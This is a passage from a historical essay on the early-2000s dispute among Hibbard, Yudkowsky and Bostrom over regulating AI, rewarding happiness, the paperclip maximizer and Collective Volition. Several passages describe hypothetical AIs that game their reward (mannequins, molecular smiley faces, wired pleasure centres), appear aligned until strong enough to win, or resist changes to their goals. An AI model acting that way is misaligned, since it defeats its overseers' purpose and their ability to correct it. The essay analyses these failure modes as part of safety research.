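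He also argued from the number of lives at stake. A traffic controller is responsible for a few million lives, while a superintelligence would affect some six billion, so on a simple count a 0.1 per cent chance of the superintelligence deserves as much attention as the certainty of the traffic controller. He said he was not strict about such arithmetic, but he thought the point about which case to prepare for was valid. He also asked readers who doubted a three-hour takeoff what harm it could do to build the Friendly AIs first and send them ahead to check.

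If Friendliness made an AI slower or more expensive, it would harm whoever built the AI. Yudkowsky doubted that Friendliness would have this effect, but said that if it did, a responsible builder should "take the performance hit and be done with it". In a hard takeoff this might do the builder little harm, because the first project to succeed would have no rivals left. In the gradual takeoff that Goertzel expected, the builder would have to sell the slower AI against faster ones for years. Vinge had made this objection to safety rules in 1993, and Goertzel expected AIs that served different companies to adopt their owners' rivalries. Goals strong enough for a hard takeoff should also survive a gradual one, but they would not affect what other builders choose to make.

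## The 2003 dispute over regulation and machine values

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, sent a critique of SIAI's work to SL4 and a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He agreed with the institute that superintelligence was coming and could be extremely dangerous, but he worried less about mistakes in its design than about the corporations and governments that would own it. He wanted a public movement to push elected politicians to regulate these owners.

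Hibbard had published his own proposal in 2001, in an article called "Super-intelligent Machines", and then in a book. It relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Hibbard wanted the reward to be human happiness. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy. Hibbard called the result "unconditional love for all humans" in a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted against him.

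### The charges against SIAI

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, put politics first. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had counted on the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to make an AI Friendly. Hibbard thought that researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would choose the AIs' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. If a researcher objected, a government might seize the work, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

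He also complained that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so a company could interpret them however it liked. The full definition of Friendliness did not help, because an AI could apply it only after studying most of humanity closely enough to separate what all people share from what varies between them. The AI would be superintelligent by then, and until that point its programmers would decide what it learned to value.

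Yudkowsky replied shortly after midnight and largely accepted the complaint about vagueness. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed it was alarming that he did not have the full specification. But he said he had never meant anyone to enforce the guidelines. He would be astonished if he could get even willing, hard-working programmers to understand the method, and he saw no chance of imposing it on unwilling ones. He was looking for definitions that would work inside a machine, rather than the kind Hibbard wanted, which an inspector could hold a company to.

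Hibbard's last charge, that SIAI had too narrow a model of intelligence, was not resolved. He had written that Bayesian reasoning, which means updating probabilities based on evidence, was not enough for intelligence without learning from experience. Yudkowsky thought he was proposing a non-Bayesian form of reasoning and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard answered that he had never said "Non-Bayesian".

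Another SL4 member, Durant Schoon, defended the institute on 14 May. He thought it safer for an AI to understand why its values were good than for a programmer to fix them permanently, because an AI that understood their sources could reconstruct them if something corrupted them. Hibbard replied that this would not work, because "values can only be derived from other values". An AI that judges one set of values better than another must already have a standard for comparing them.

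Hibbard was right about this. Causal validity, Yudkowsky's method for correcting an AI's values, also needed such a standard. But the point does not show that anyone can write the standard down in a sentence or two, and it later counted against Hibbard's own proposal.

### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky denied that people had conflicting interests in a superintelligence's goals. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that people in 2003 were probably barbarians by the standards of any future civilisation, so nobody should impose their present morality on the next billion years. Builders should give the AI the human ability to improve morally, and should base it on the whole species rather than one person or culture. Anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it fair ones. People who wanted to seize the AI for themselves were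 "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", he said, because they did not understand the problem and would destroy the world by accident before they could rule it.

But somebody who could give an AI fair values could also give it unfair ones. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to do this would use the skill for something "so small and mean". In 1998 he had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. He no longer believed that about machines, but he now assumed something similar about the people who designed them. His only real argument was that such a person would deeply understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating although each is tempted to cheat. But understanding the game does not remove the temptation, and on Yudkowsky's own view of a hard takeoff, the builder of the first superintelligence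 would not need anyone's cooperation afterwards.

He also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. They included the claims that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, that anyone can make an AI do anything, and that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe. Hibbard protested that he had never called safe AI easy. He pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear power, and that Americans had decided through politics to stop building new plants. The comparison is only partly helpful, because reactor inspectors can rely on well-tested physics, and nobody in 2003 had a comparable theory of what goals an AI would have.

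On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about speed. People would have time for regulation and careful review if AI came gradually, but not if one project made a sudden breakthrough. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because nobody was making real progress on connecting words to sights, sounds and other experience. He expected the singularity to come years or decades after those machines, because difficult technical problems would probably remain and the machines would have a great deal to learn.

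A government can control who may attempt a hard takeoff before one begins, so speed does not explain the whole dispute. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce an AI without understanding what they were doing. At the end of the month, Hibbard proposed a limit on large computers, which would address that danger. The two men therefore had a reason to agree on the limit, but neither remarked on this shared reason.

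### What the lists thought of regulation

On 26 May Hibbard set out three possible policies:

- Prohibit AI, as Joy had advocated.
- Allow it without regulation, which Hibbard attributed to SIAI and "most members of the SL4 mailing list".
- Allow it but regulate it, his own choice.

He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because people would build outlaw AIs unless the whole world gave up technological progress. He also considered unregulated AI politically impossible, because once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, voters would no more accept it than unregulated nuclear power. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at "close to 1.0" but did not calculate it.

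Members had objected that regulation would slow honest projects and let a dishonest one win. Hibbard answered that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped the world would be more democratic and cooperative by the time it mattered.

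Hibbard's estimate of opinion on SL4 was his impression of people who were arguing with him. The few members whose messages he kept on his website opposed or doubted him, but for different reasons. Schoon wrote that no regulation could help in a rapid ascent, which leaves open what he would have wanted in a slow one. Goertzel thought regulation potentially relevant to a soft takeoff, but he expected a "semi-hard" one. Samantha Atkins objected to giving the public any authority over the matter because, she wrote, most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. On the Extropians list in 2000, Leitl had wanted controls at least as strict as Hibbard's. Hibbard may have been right about most of the active members of SL4, but these messages cannot confirm it, and subscribers who agreed with him had less reason to write.

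Hibbard accused SIAI of "contempt for the democratic process" and compared the debate to his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. As evidence he linked to Atkins's message and a 29 May message by Yudkowsky, both of which he had cut to a paragraph. Atkins's paragraph supports the charge fairly well, but Yudkowsky's is mostly about competence. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy "does not confer infallibility", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

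In 1999 Yudkowsky had told singularitarians to oppose or evade any regulation of AI, because it would delay something good. By 2003 he thought that a badly designed AI would kill everyone, but he still opposed regulation. His new fear seems to have strengthened his distrust of government, because he trusted fewer people to work on the problem as he came to think it was harder. Hibbard had a similar fear but supported regulation. He thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, respecting humanity meant asking for its consent as well as wanting it to be safe.

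Yudkowsky's argument from incompetence also applies to private builders. He told Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. On that view nearly every AI project was unsafe, which is a strong reason to stop most of them, but he proposed no way to do so in these messages. When Hibbard warned that researchers would sell out to wealthy organisations, Yudkowsky answered that he was not for sale and that he controlled only his own choices.

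### A draft law

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, but he produced a draft on 29 May. It required any machine that learned, and could perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. People could apply to exempt harmless programs above the limit.

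The limit was a guess at the point where machines might become significantly more intelligent than people, and it was 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer that Hibbard linked to as an example of where AI would probably first appear. (A single high-end AI chip now exceeds it, at the low precision that AI programs use.) He described a strict and a looser way to enforce the rule:

| | Strict version | Looser version |
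|---|---|---|
| Who may build | Only a government project, perhaps with several competing designs | The government and licensed private projects |
| Who checks | The National Academies of Engineering and Science oversee reviews of every design | The same, with inspectors inside the private design teams |
| Burden of proof | Other projects are illegal, apart from the exemptions | Designers must convince the inspectors |

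Under Hibbard's plan, powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Police would use informers, since an AI is hard to build without many people knowing, and such people take bribes and fall out with one another. Treaties would cover military projects in other countries. Hibbard also listed things that might defeat the plan, such as Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations and hiring geniuses to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan.

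The strict version fits badly with his first charge against SIAI. He had warned that governments would give their AIs military and political aims, yet this version would give one government a monopoly. He answered that an aggressive public movement, like those for consumer protection and the environment, would hold the government accountable. He did not explain how such a movement would supervise a secret weapons project like the original Manhattan Project.

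Yudkowsky criticized the reward itself in a message that survives partly in Hibbard's reply. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could satisfy a rule about happy faces and voices with "euphoride", evidently an imaginary pleasure drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In his view, the AI would appear to work as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. He said he was not given to passing regulations, but if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal".

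If Yudkowsky was right, the draft law was worse than no law, because it would require every legal project to make the same mistake, while unregulated companies would at least make different ones. That is a serious objection to fixing an AI's goals by statute before anyone knows which goals are safe, but it does not apply to licences, inspections or limits on computing power, which made up most of Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky had also come close to meeting his own challenge. If the design was invariably fatal, a ban on it was a specific regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, provided that anyone could enforce it.

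### The smiling faces

Hibbard replied that only a stupid machine would be satisfied with mannequins. An intelligent AI would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. A baby begins by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother. Hibbard wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

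Schoon had already asked why an AI would elaborate its simple values in this way. Hibbard replied that this was the same as creating subgoals in SIAI's design. But in that design, an AI that values happy faces will look after people's friendships only until it finds a better way to get happy faces. Hibbard had also written on 26 May that "values and intelligence are independent", which would mean that an AI can fully understand what people want and still value only their happy faces.

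The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted the 2001 article and asked whether an AI built that way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as people do, and so would not be fooled. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) publicly accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He objected that the example assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

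Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. Any AI could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, he argued, but it might still count both as examples of what it valued.

| | In the training examples? | What the trainers want | What the AI may have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Counts | Counts |
| Dog, cat or boat | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
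| Molecular smiley face | No | Does not count | Counts |

The trainers cannot see the difference between the last two columns as long as they test the AI only on people, animals and boats. Examples alone leave many possible rules open. A black-and-white picture of three by three dots can take 512 forms, and there are 2<sup>512</sup> ways to sort these into "smile" and "not a smile". If a trainer labels 100 of the pictures, there are still 2<sup>412</sup> ways to sort the rest. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and more computing power does not by itself make it generalise as its trainers would.

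Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a well-known story. In it, US Army researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it worked on all their test pictures but failed for the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true, but the statistical point holds either way.

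Hibbard gave a better answer in 2006 than in 2003. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, so a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with people when it learns categories will learn to classify as they do. He had already given up hard-wiring in a 2004 paper. One part of the new design would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded for agreement with people, and another would learn to act to produce happiness as the first part defined it.

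Hibbard was right that machines can learn such distinctions. Ordinary image-recognition programs now easily tell a drawn smiley from a person's face. But his new design still rewarded a sign, now an expression of agreement instead of a smile. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the AI from making tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply that people would not classify the speakers as people, but that helps only if the AI has correctly learned what counts as a person before it can manufacture the agreement.

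In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would still go wrong even if it knew exactly which expressions Hibbard would call a smile. It would work well while it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it became powerful enough it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, thought that rewarding real happiness would fail too, because the AI could switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, and asked why the AI would do something that Powell could clearly see people would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas the AI cared only about making them happy.

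The quarrel lasted partly because the two men meant different things by "intelligence". Hibbard considered it a failure of intelligence for a system to count mannequins as happy people, while Yudkowsky thought such a system might predict and control the world very well and simply have the wrong goal. Hibbard had some reason to complain about the 2006 draft, which did not clearly separate what a network could recognise from what a superintelligence would want. But he still called the scenario inconsistent after Yudkowsky separated the two questions on 12 June.

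### What Hibbard changed

On 7 June 2006 Hibbard repudiated the idea of hard-wiring an AI to recognize happiness, though he was not sure that it was bound to fail. He kept long-term human happiness as the reward and asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version. The AI would now treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by multiplying them, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The conditions close some loopholes, and they show that Hibbard had begun to look for ways a powerful machine might follow his wording but defeat his purpose. They do not explain how the AI would come to share the human meaning of "happy".

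Yudkowsky had moved further from his own 2001 work, *Creating Friendly AI*. He said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, apart from a standard piece of mathematics. He also called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". On those grounds he declined to drop the quotation from Hibbard's article, but he offered a footnote about the 2004 design and a link to Hibbard's reply.

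In 2012 Hibbard published a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", presumably about the same article. In his list of works in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he also describes a May 2012 paper on wireheading. He proposed that an AI should judge outcomes by its learned model of the world, so that it would assign a low value to deceiving itself. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about foresight in 2001. Hibbard's proposal deals with an AI that tampers with its own perceptions. It would not by itself stop an AI from building real mannequins if its goal counted them.

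"Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" followed later that year. Hibbard defined an AI agent mathematically and argued that it would avoid the known types of risk to humans. In 2003 he had told Schoon that the main danger was powerful people with bad intentions, but now he was writing about machines that do harm nobody intended. The Singularity Institute gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference, and in December he became a research associate there.

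In 2006 he complained that the Singularity Summit conference should have included somebody who wanted to regulate AI without banning it. He kept asking for public control of AI and openness about its purposes, through letters to newspapers, a petition and a response to the White House. The New York Times printed some of his letters on other subjects but rejected most of those about regulating AI.

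## Whose values? Bostrom's papers and Collective Volition, 2002 to 2004

In 1998 Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would build a superintelligence that cared only about park benches, but in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) he described how people might build something similar by accident. The paper surveyed the ways humanity could lose its whole future. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Hanson and Brian Atkins commented on the paper, and Bostrom discussed it with Joy.

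By this definition, a world war is not an existential disaster if humanity eventually recovers. A permanent halt to technology is one even if nobody dies of it, because Bostrom counted becoming posthuman as part of humanity's potential. He could therefore treat Joy's fear of extinction and More's fear of stagnation as two cases of the same problem. He sorted the disasters into four groups:

| Group | What happens | Where superintelligence comes in |
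|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | People give it goals that lead it to destroy them |
| Crunches | Human life goes on but never becomes posthuman | Not among the causes he lists |
| Shrieks | Posthumans arise, but achieve only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | It has faulty goals, or serves a small group |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | A friendly one might prevent this |

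Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, mainly to start a discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, ahead of engineered diseases but behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but gave no separate figure for superintelligence.

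His example of bad programming was mistakenly turning a subgoal into a supergoal. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Minsky had said something very similar in 2000, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it.

The whimpers resemble what Leitl and Goertzel had predicted for AIs. Bostrom feared that posthumans who spent part of their resources on things they enjoyed would lose out to others who spent everything on growth. A society could protect them by taxing those who spent everything on growth, but only if every rival society did the same. He thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a world with a single independent agent at the highest level. That agent could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

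### Paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom replaced the calculating device with a better-remembered example, a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He first used it to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. Later in the paper, he supposed that a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine would then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

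The paperclip machine is essentially the same as the park-bench machine, except that Bostrom now supposed that its goal came from a mistake, whereas he had earlier looked for a choice behind it. He did not say what kind of mistake would make a machine pursue paperclips in particular, so the example is less useful as a forecast than as an illustration that a mind can be extremely capable and still have a worthless goal.

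Bostrom also explained why such a mistake would last. A system with one clear top goal judges any change to that goal by the goal it already has, so it has a reason to refuse. He offered this as reassurance that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would not deliberately give it up, and so recommended building in an explicit top goal. But a system whose top goal was making paperclips would have the same reason to keep it, which is why Yudkowsky's 2001 design had treated the AI's description of its goal as open to correction.

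Bostrom wanted the superintelligence to benefit at least all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. He did not think the exact shares mattered much, since even a tiny share of such vast benefits could give somebody a very long and very good life. He also suggested that people could avoid writing their values down. If they were unsure how to judge an outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence.

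Bostrom still advised people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", so that it could help them with the dangers of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for hurrying in 1998. Bostrom did not say how much delay he would accept for an improvement in safety.

### What Yudkowsky says changed

Yudkowsky later wrote that his own views broke down at about this time. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. With this plan, he could admit a 10 per cent, and later a 20 per cent, chance that he had been wrong without having to stop and start again. He gave up the idea of an open-source project, but he still meant SIAI to begin programming as soon as it had enough money.

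In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that the break came from a science-fiction story he never finished. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection for a paper on how intelligence works. The story added a third case, a physical device that neither thought nor evolved but forced a particular outcome and whatever had to happen first. He asked what the three had in common and concluded that each was an "optimization process", something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

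Earlier, when Yudkowsky imagined an agent with goals, he could also imagine it wondering whether its goals were wise, or realising that its programmers had meant something else. A device that merely selects outcomes does neither unless somebody builds that in. He now pictured a mind as a model that connects actions to outcomes, plus a utility function that scores the outcomes. In the standard mathematics, such a system chooses the action *a* with the largest sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*. More intelligence improves the probabilities *P* but not the scores *U*, which depend on how somebody built the machine. Yudkowsky concluded that with the right *U* an optimiser would steer the future anywhere.

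He then reexamined his 1997 design and decided that it would have killed everyone for nothing. He thought that, as far as the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This fits the interim goal he had wanted to give it, because a machine that works towards a goal it does not yet have can only collect the means to pursue one.

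A commenter called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, do not fit this description, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to end up fitting it. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a utility function, but stood by the insight. Roko's objection limits how confidently one can apply the formula to an AI whose design nobody knows yet. It does not make the 1997 plan workable, because that plan depended on the AI finding better goals when nobody had built in a way to recognise them.

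In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had once constructed careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge. He now saw that neither those arguments, nor good intentions, nor being the best of the available projects would have protected anybody if the design was wrong. As he put it, "Nature was allowed to kill me". He concluded that he should have said "I'm not ready", which he thought was very hard for an AI researcher to say, because people respect those who have code or at least claim to be ready to write it.

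The date is uncertain. Yudkowsky gave late 2002 in that post, but in another he said that he was not sure of the order of events or even the year. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final realisation in 2003. A commenter who remembered the period thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. The latest possible date is May 2003, because by then he was warning Hibbard that an AI could appear to work and then kill everyone, and admitting that he had no full specification of Friendliness.

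In 2004 he gave a kinder account of his younger self. He recalled making a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen and not acknowledging the problem until he was twenty. He was twenty until September 2000, so this agrees with the messages of that summer. But he said he then immediately asked how to build a goal system that people could correct. He did not mention two more years of wanting to charge ahead, or a collapse at the end of them. The collapse may well have happened, but the evidence for it is a recollection from six years later.

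### What a person wants and what they ask for

Yudkowsky wrote "Collective Volition" in May 2004 and put it on the SL4 wiki. Readers now usually find it under its later title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He wrote it to say what a Friendly AI should do, but warned that the hardest part was giving an AI any goal at all that did not end with it covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

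Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is what he asks for, and his *volition* is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Somebody who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him.

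In this case it is easy to get from the decision to the volition, because one fact makes the difference. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more. Fred would then ask for box B.
- They thought faster. Somebody planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler one.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. The AI can see that his real motive is hatred, which Fred believes never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow. So killing Steve is not part of his volition.
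- They had grown up farther together. People influence one another, and the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

He had three provisional measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person will want the banana only if they don't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

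Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another this way. He wrote that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering with other people for their own good.

### How the wishes combine

The AI would act only where many people's volitions agreed, which Yudkowsky called coherence. Strong and settled wishes would count for more than weak or muddled ones. He suggested that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

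He also made it easier to stop something than to start it. He gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but not a good enough reason to fill people's lives with it. If the volitions were too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

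The AI would first apply all this to the question of what should replace it. Yudkowsky called the plan an "initial dynamic", a starting process that would work out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be an improved version of itself, a constitution, or no AI at all. When he first wrote the essay, he confused this purpose with the idea of a pleasant world to live in. He noticed the mistake two days later and added a correction. The rules that made it hard to act without wide agreement would also make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt, so he no longer thought those rules necessarily belonged in the initial dynamic.

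On 12 June Michael Roy Ames suggested on SL4 that the collective volition was data the AI would use to find out what humans wanted. Yudkowsky replied that it was not data used by the AI, and that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". The difference is important for safety because an AI that consults people's wishes as data needs a further goal to determine what it does with them, and that goal could be wrong.

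Yudkowsky preferred this roundabout method to a list of good principles because he thought any list would leave too much out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives. Even if programmers copied ten of them into an AI almost perfectly, the AI would ignore the rest, and might, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He complained that other proposals made no provision for programmers choosing the wrong principles.

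### Whose volition?

"Collective Volition" was Yudkowsky's first thorough answer to Leitl, who had wanted him to call his goal "Eliezer-Friendly". Yudkowsky proposed to use the volitions of everyone then alive, some six billion people, and to give the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. He compared himself to al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence. He would not want them to build in their own morality, so he concluded that he should not build in his. The best advice he could give them was to include everyone in the world, and he thought he should follow it too.

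The essay ends with reader questions that Yudkowsky selected. Samantha Atkins asked whether the best vision might belong to a rare individual and be what most people would want once they were wise enough. He replied that the second half of her question described exactly what the AI was supposed to work out, and that programmers who chose the wise people themselves would be taking over the world by proxy.

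Christian Rovner worried about a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined that only a fifth of humanity was kind. The other four fifths might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the kind fifth. Yudkowsky agreed that the design did not rule this out, but he refused to add a bill of rights because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Rovner said he supposed he was a libertarian, and that he disliked any system that could coerce individuals.

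Yudkowsky answered that someone who is unsure should start with the collective system, because it can later decide to leave each person alone, while a system that starts by giving each person their own wish cannot later become collective. He also thought that strict individualism would harm infants, whose minds at six months contain no wish to grow up into human beings.

This argument holds only if the collective system stays open to change. If a cruel majority used its first vote to exclude everyone else, as Yudkowsky admitted it might, that would be irreversible too. The choice of who votes first raises the same problem. Yudkowsky would let humanity decide whether to include chimpanzees, but that vote may well go differently than it would if chimpanzees took part. Bostrom, by contrast, had wanted many other creatures to benefit from the beginning.

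### Would it converge, and could anyone compute it?

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect agreement, since some disputes rest on factual mistakes and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King extends to everyone and adds up. These reasons are less persuasive for disagreements that don't come from ignorance or hatred. Rovner and Yudkowsky, for example, were both well informed and well meaning but could not agree about coercion.

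He accepted that there might be nothing that humanity coherently wants, and insisted that the AI must not force an answer. But an AI that shut itself down would leave the world as exposed as before to the next, less careful project, so he allowed some alternatives, such as extrapolating from an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He set a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three designs gives the programmers log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four bits and let them pick the result they liked.

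Readers often asked whether the AI could predict people without running simulations detailed enough to be people themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could imagine other people without creating them. The AI would need statistical answers, not a perfect prediction of each person. It might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree to something, and that could be enough for what he called emergency first aid. He was less sure about moral questions, because a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results, and he asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

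### Who decides to run it?

In June 2004, Yudkowsky joked to the Foresight Institute's readers in *Update to Friendly AI theory* that if he heard no objections before the singularity, he would assume "the entire human species is okay with this". But he had no better way to ask permission. Samantha Atkins called the plan an alien gift from outside humanity and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that SIAI's programmers and donors were human, so this was humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level", but under his plan nearly all of humanity would have had no part in the work.

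Yudkowsky limited the programmers to switching the AI off before a point of no return; they could never steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky saw a serious difficulty with this, because a good future might horrify people today, just as some of the moral progress made by 2000 would probably have horrified an American of 1800 who was shown it. The judge would have to tell that kind of shock from a sign that the design had failed, and he did not explain how.

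Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the new theory was better than the old guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words. But he objected that SIAI was still discounting politics before the singularity. His complaint was fair, since Yudkowsky had described in detail how an AI should consult hypothetical versions of six billion people but had said very little about consulting the people themselves.

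It is also hard to tell what SL4's members thought. Yudkowsky thought it was enjoyable but useless to speculate about what collective volition would produce, so he announced that members could argue about this on the list only if they donated to SIAI. The price was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 permanently. Members could still point out problems without paying, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as a problem.

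### More and Hanson keep to their views

In 2004 Max More drew up the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form means holding back a new technology until somebody has shown that it is safe. He considered the freedom to innovate highly valuable, and he wanted anyone who proposed a restriction to account for the harm it would do, including the benefits people would lose. The Proactionary Principle continued the argument of his 2000 reply to Joy.

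More's principle works well when people can learn from their mistakes. Bostrom had argued that trial and error does not work against existential risks, because people either do not survive to learn from the mistake or cannot undo it. But More also wanted people to weigh the size and probability of the possible harm. Somebody who believed that a badly designed AI would kill everyone could accept his principle and still favour strict controls on AI. To that extent, More and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how dangerous AI was than about how to weigh the danger.

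A later essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called Bostrom's approach to risk "precautionary rather than proactionary" and criticized it as untrue to the spirit of transhumanism. The criticism fits his papers of 2002 and 2003 poorly, because in them he counted the failure to develop technology as an existential disaster and wanted superintelligence as early as it could be developed carefully.

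Hanson had helped Bostrom with the 2002 paper, but he still doubted that one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky later argued about this again at book length. The question matters for "Collective Volition" because the plan needs a single AI that nobody can resist. If many projects advance together, as Hanson expected, none of them can put humanity's volition into effect alone, and the future depends on what all their owners want and on the laws and bargains between them. Yudkowsky did not discuss that possibility in the essay. He wrote in 2004 that he might scrap the whole idea the following year, but in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later summary of his views, he still gave it as his answer to what a Friendly AI should value.

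## How the change has been explained since

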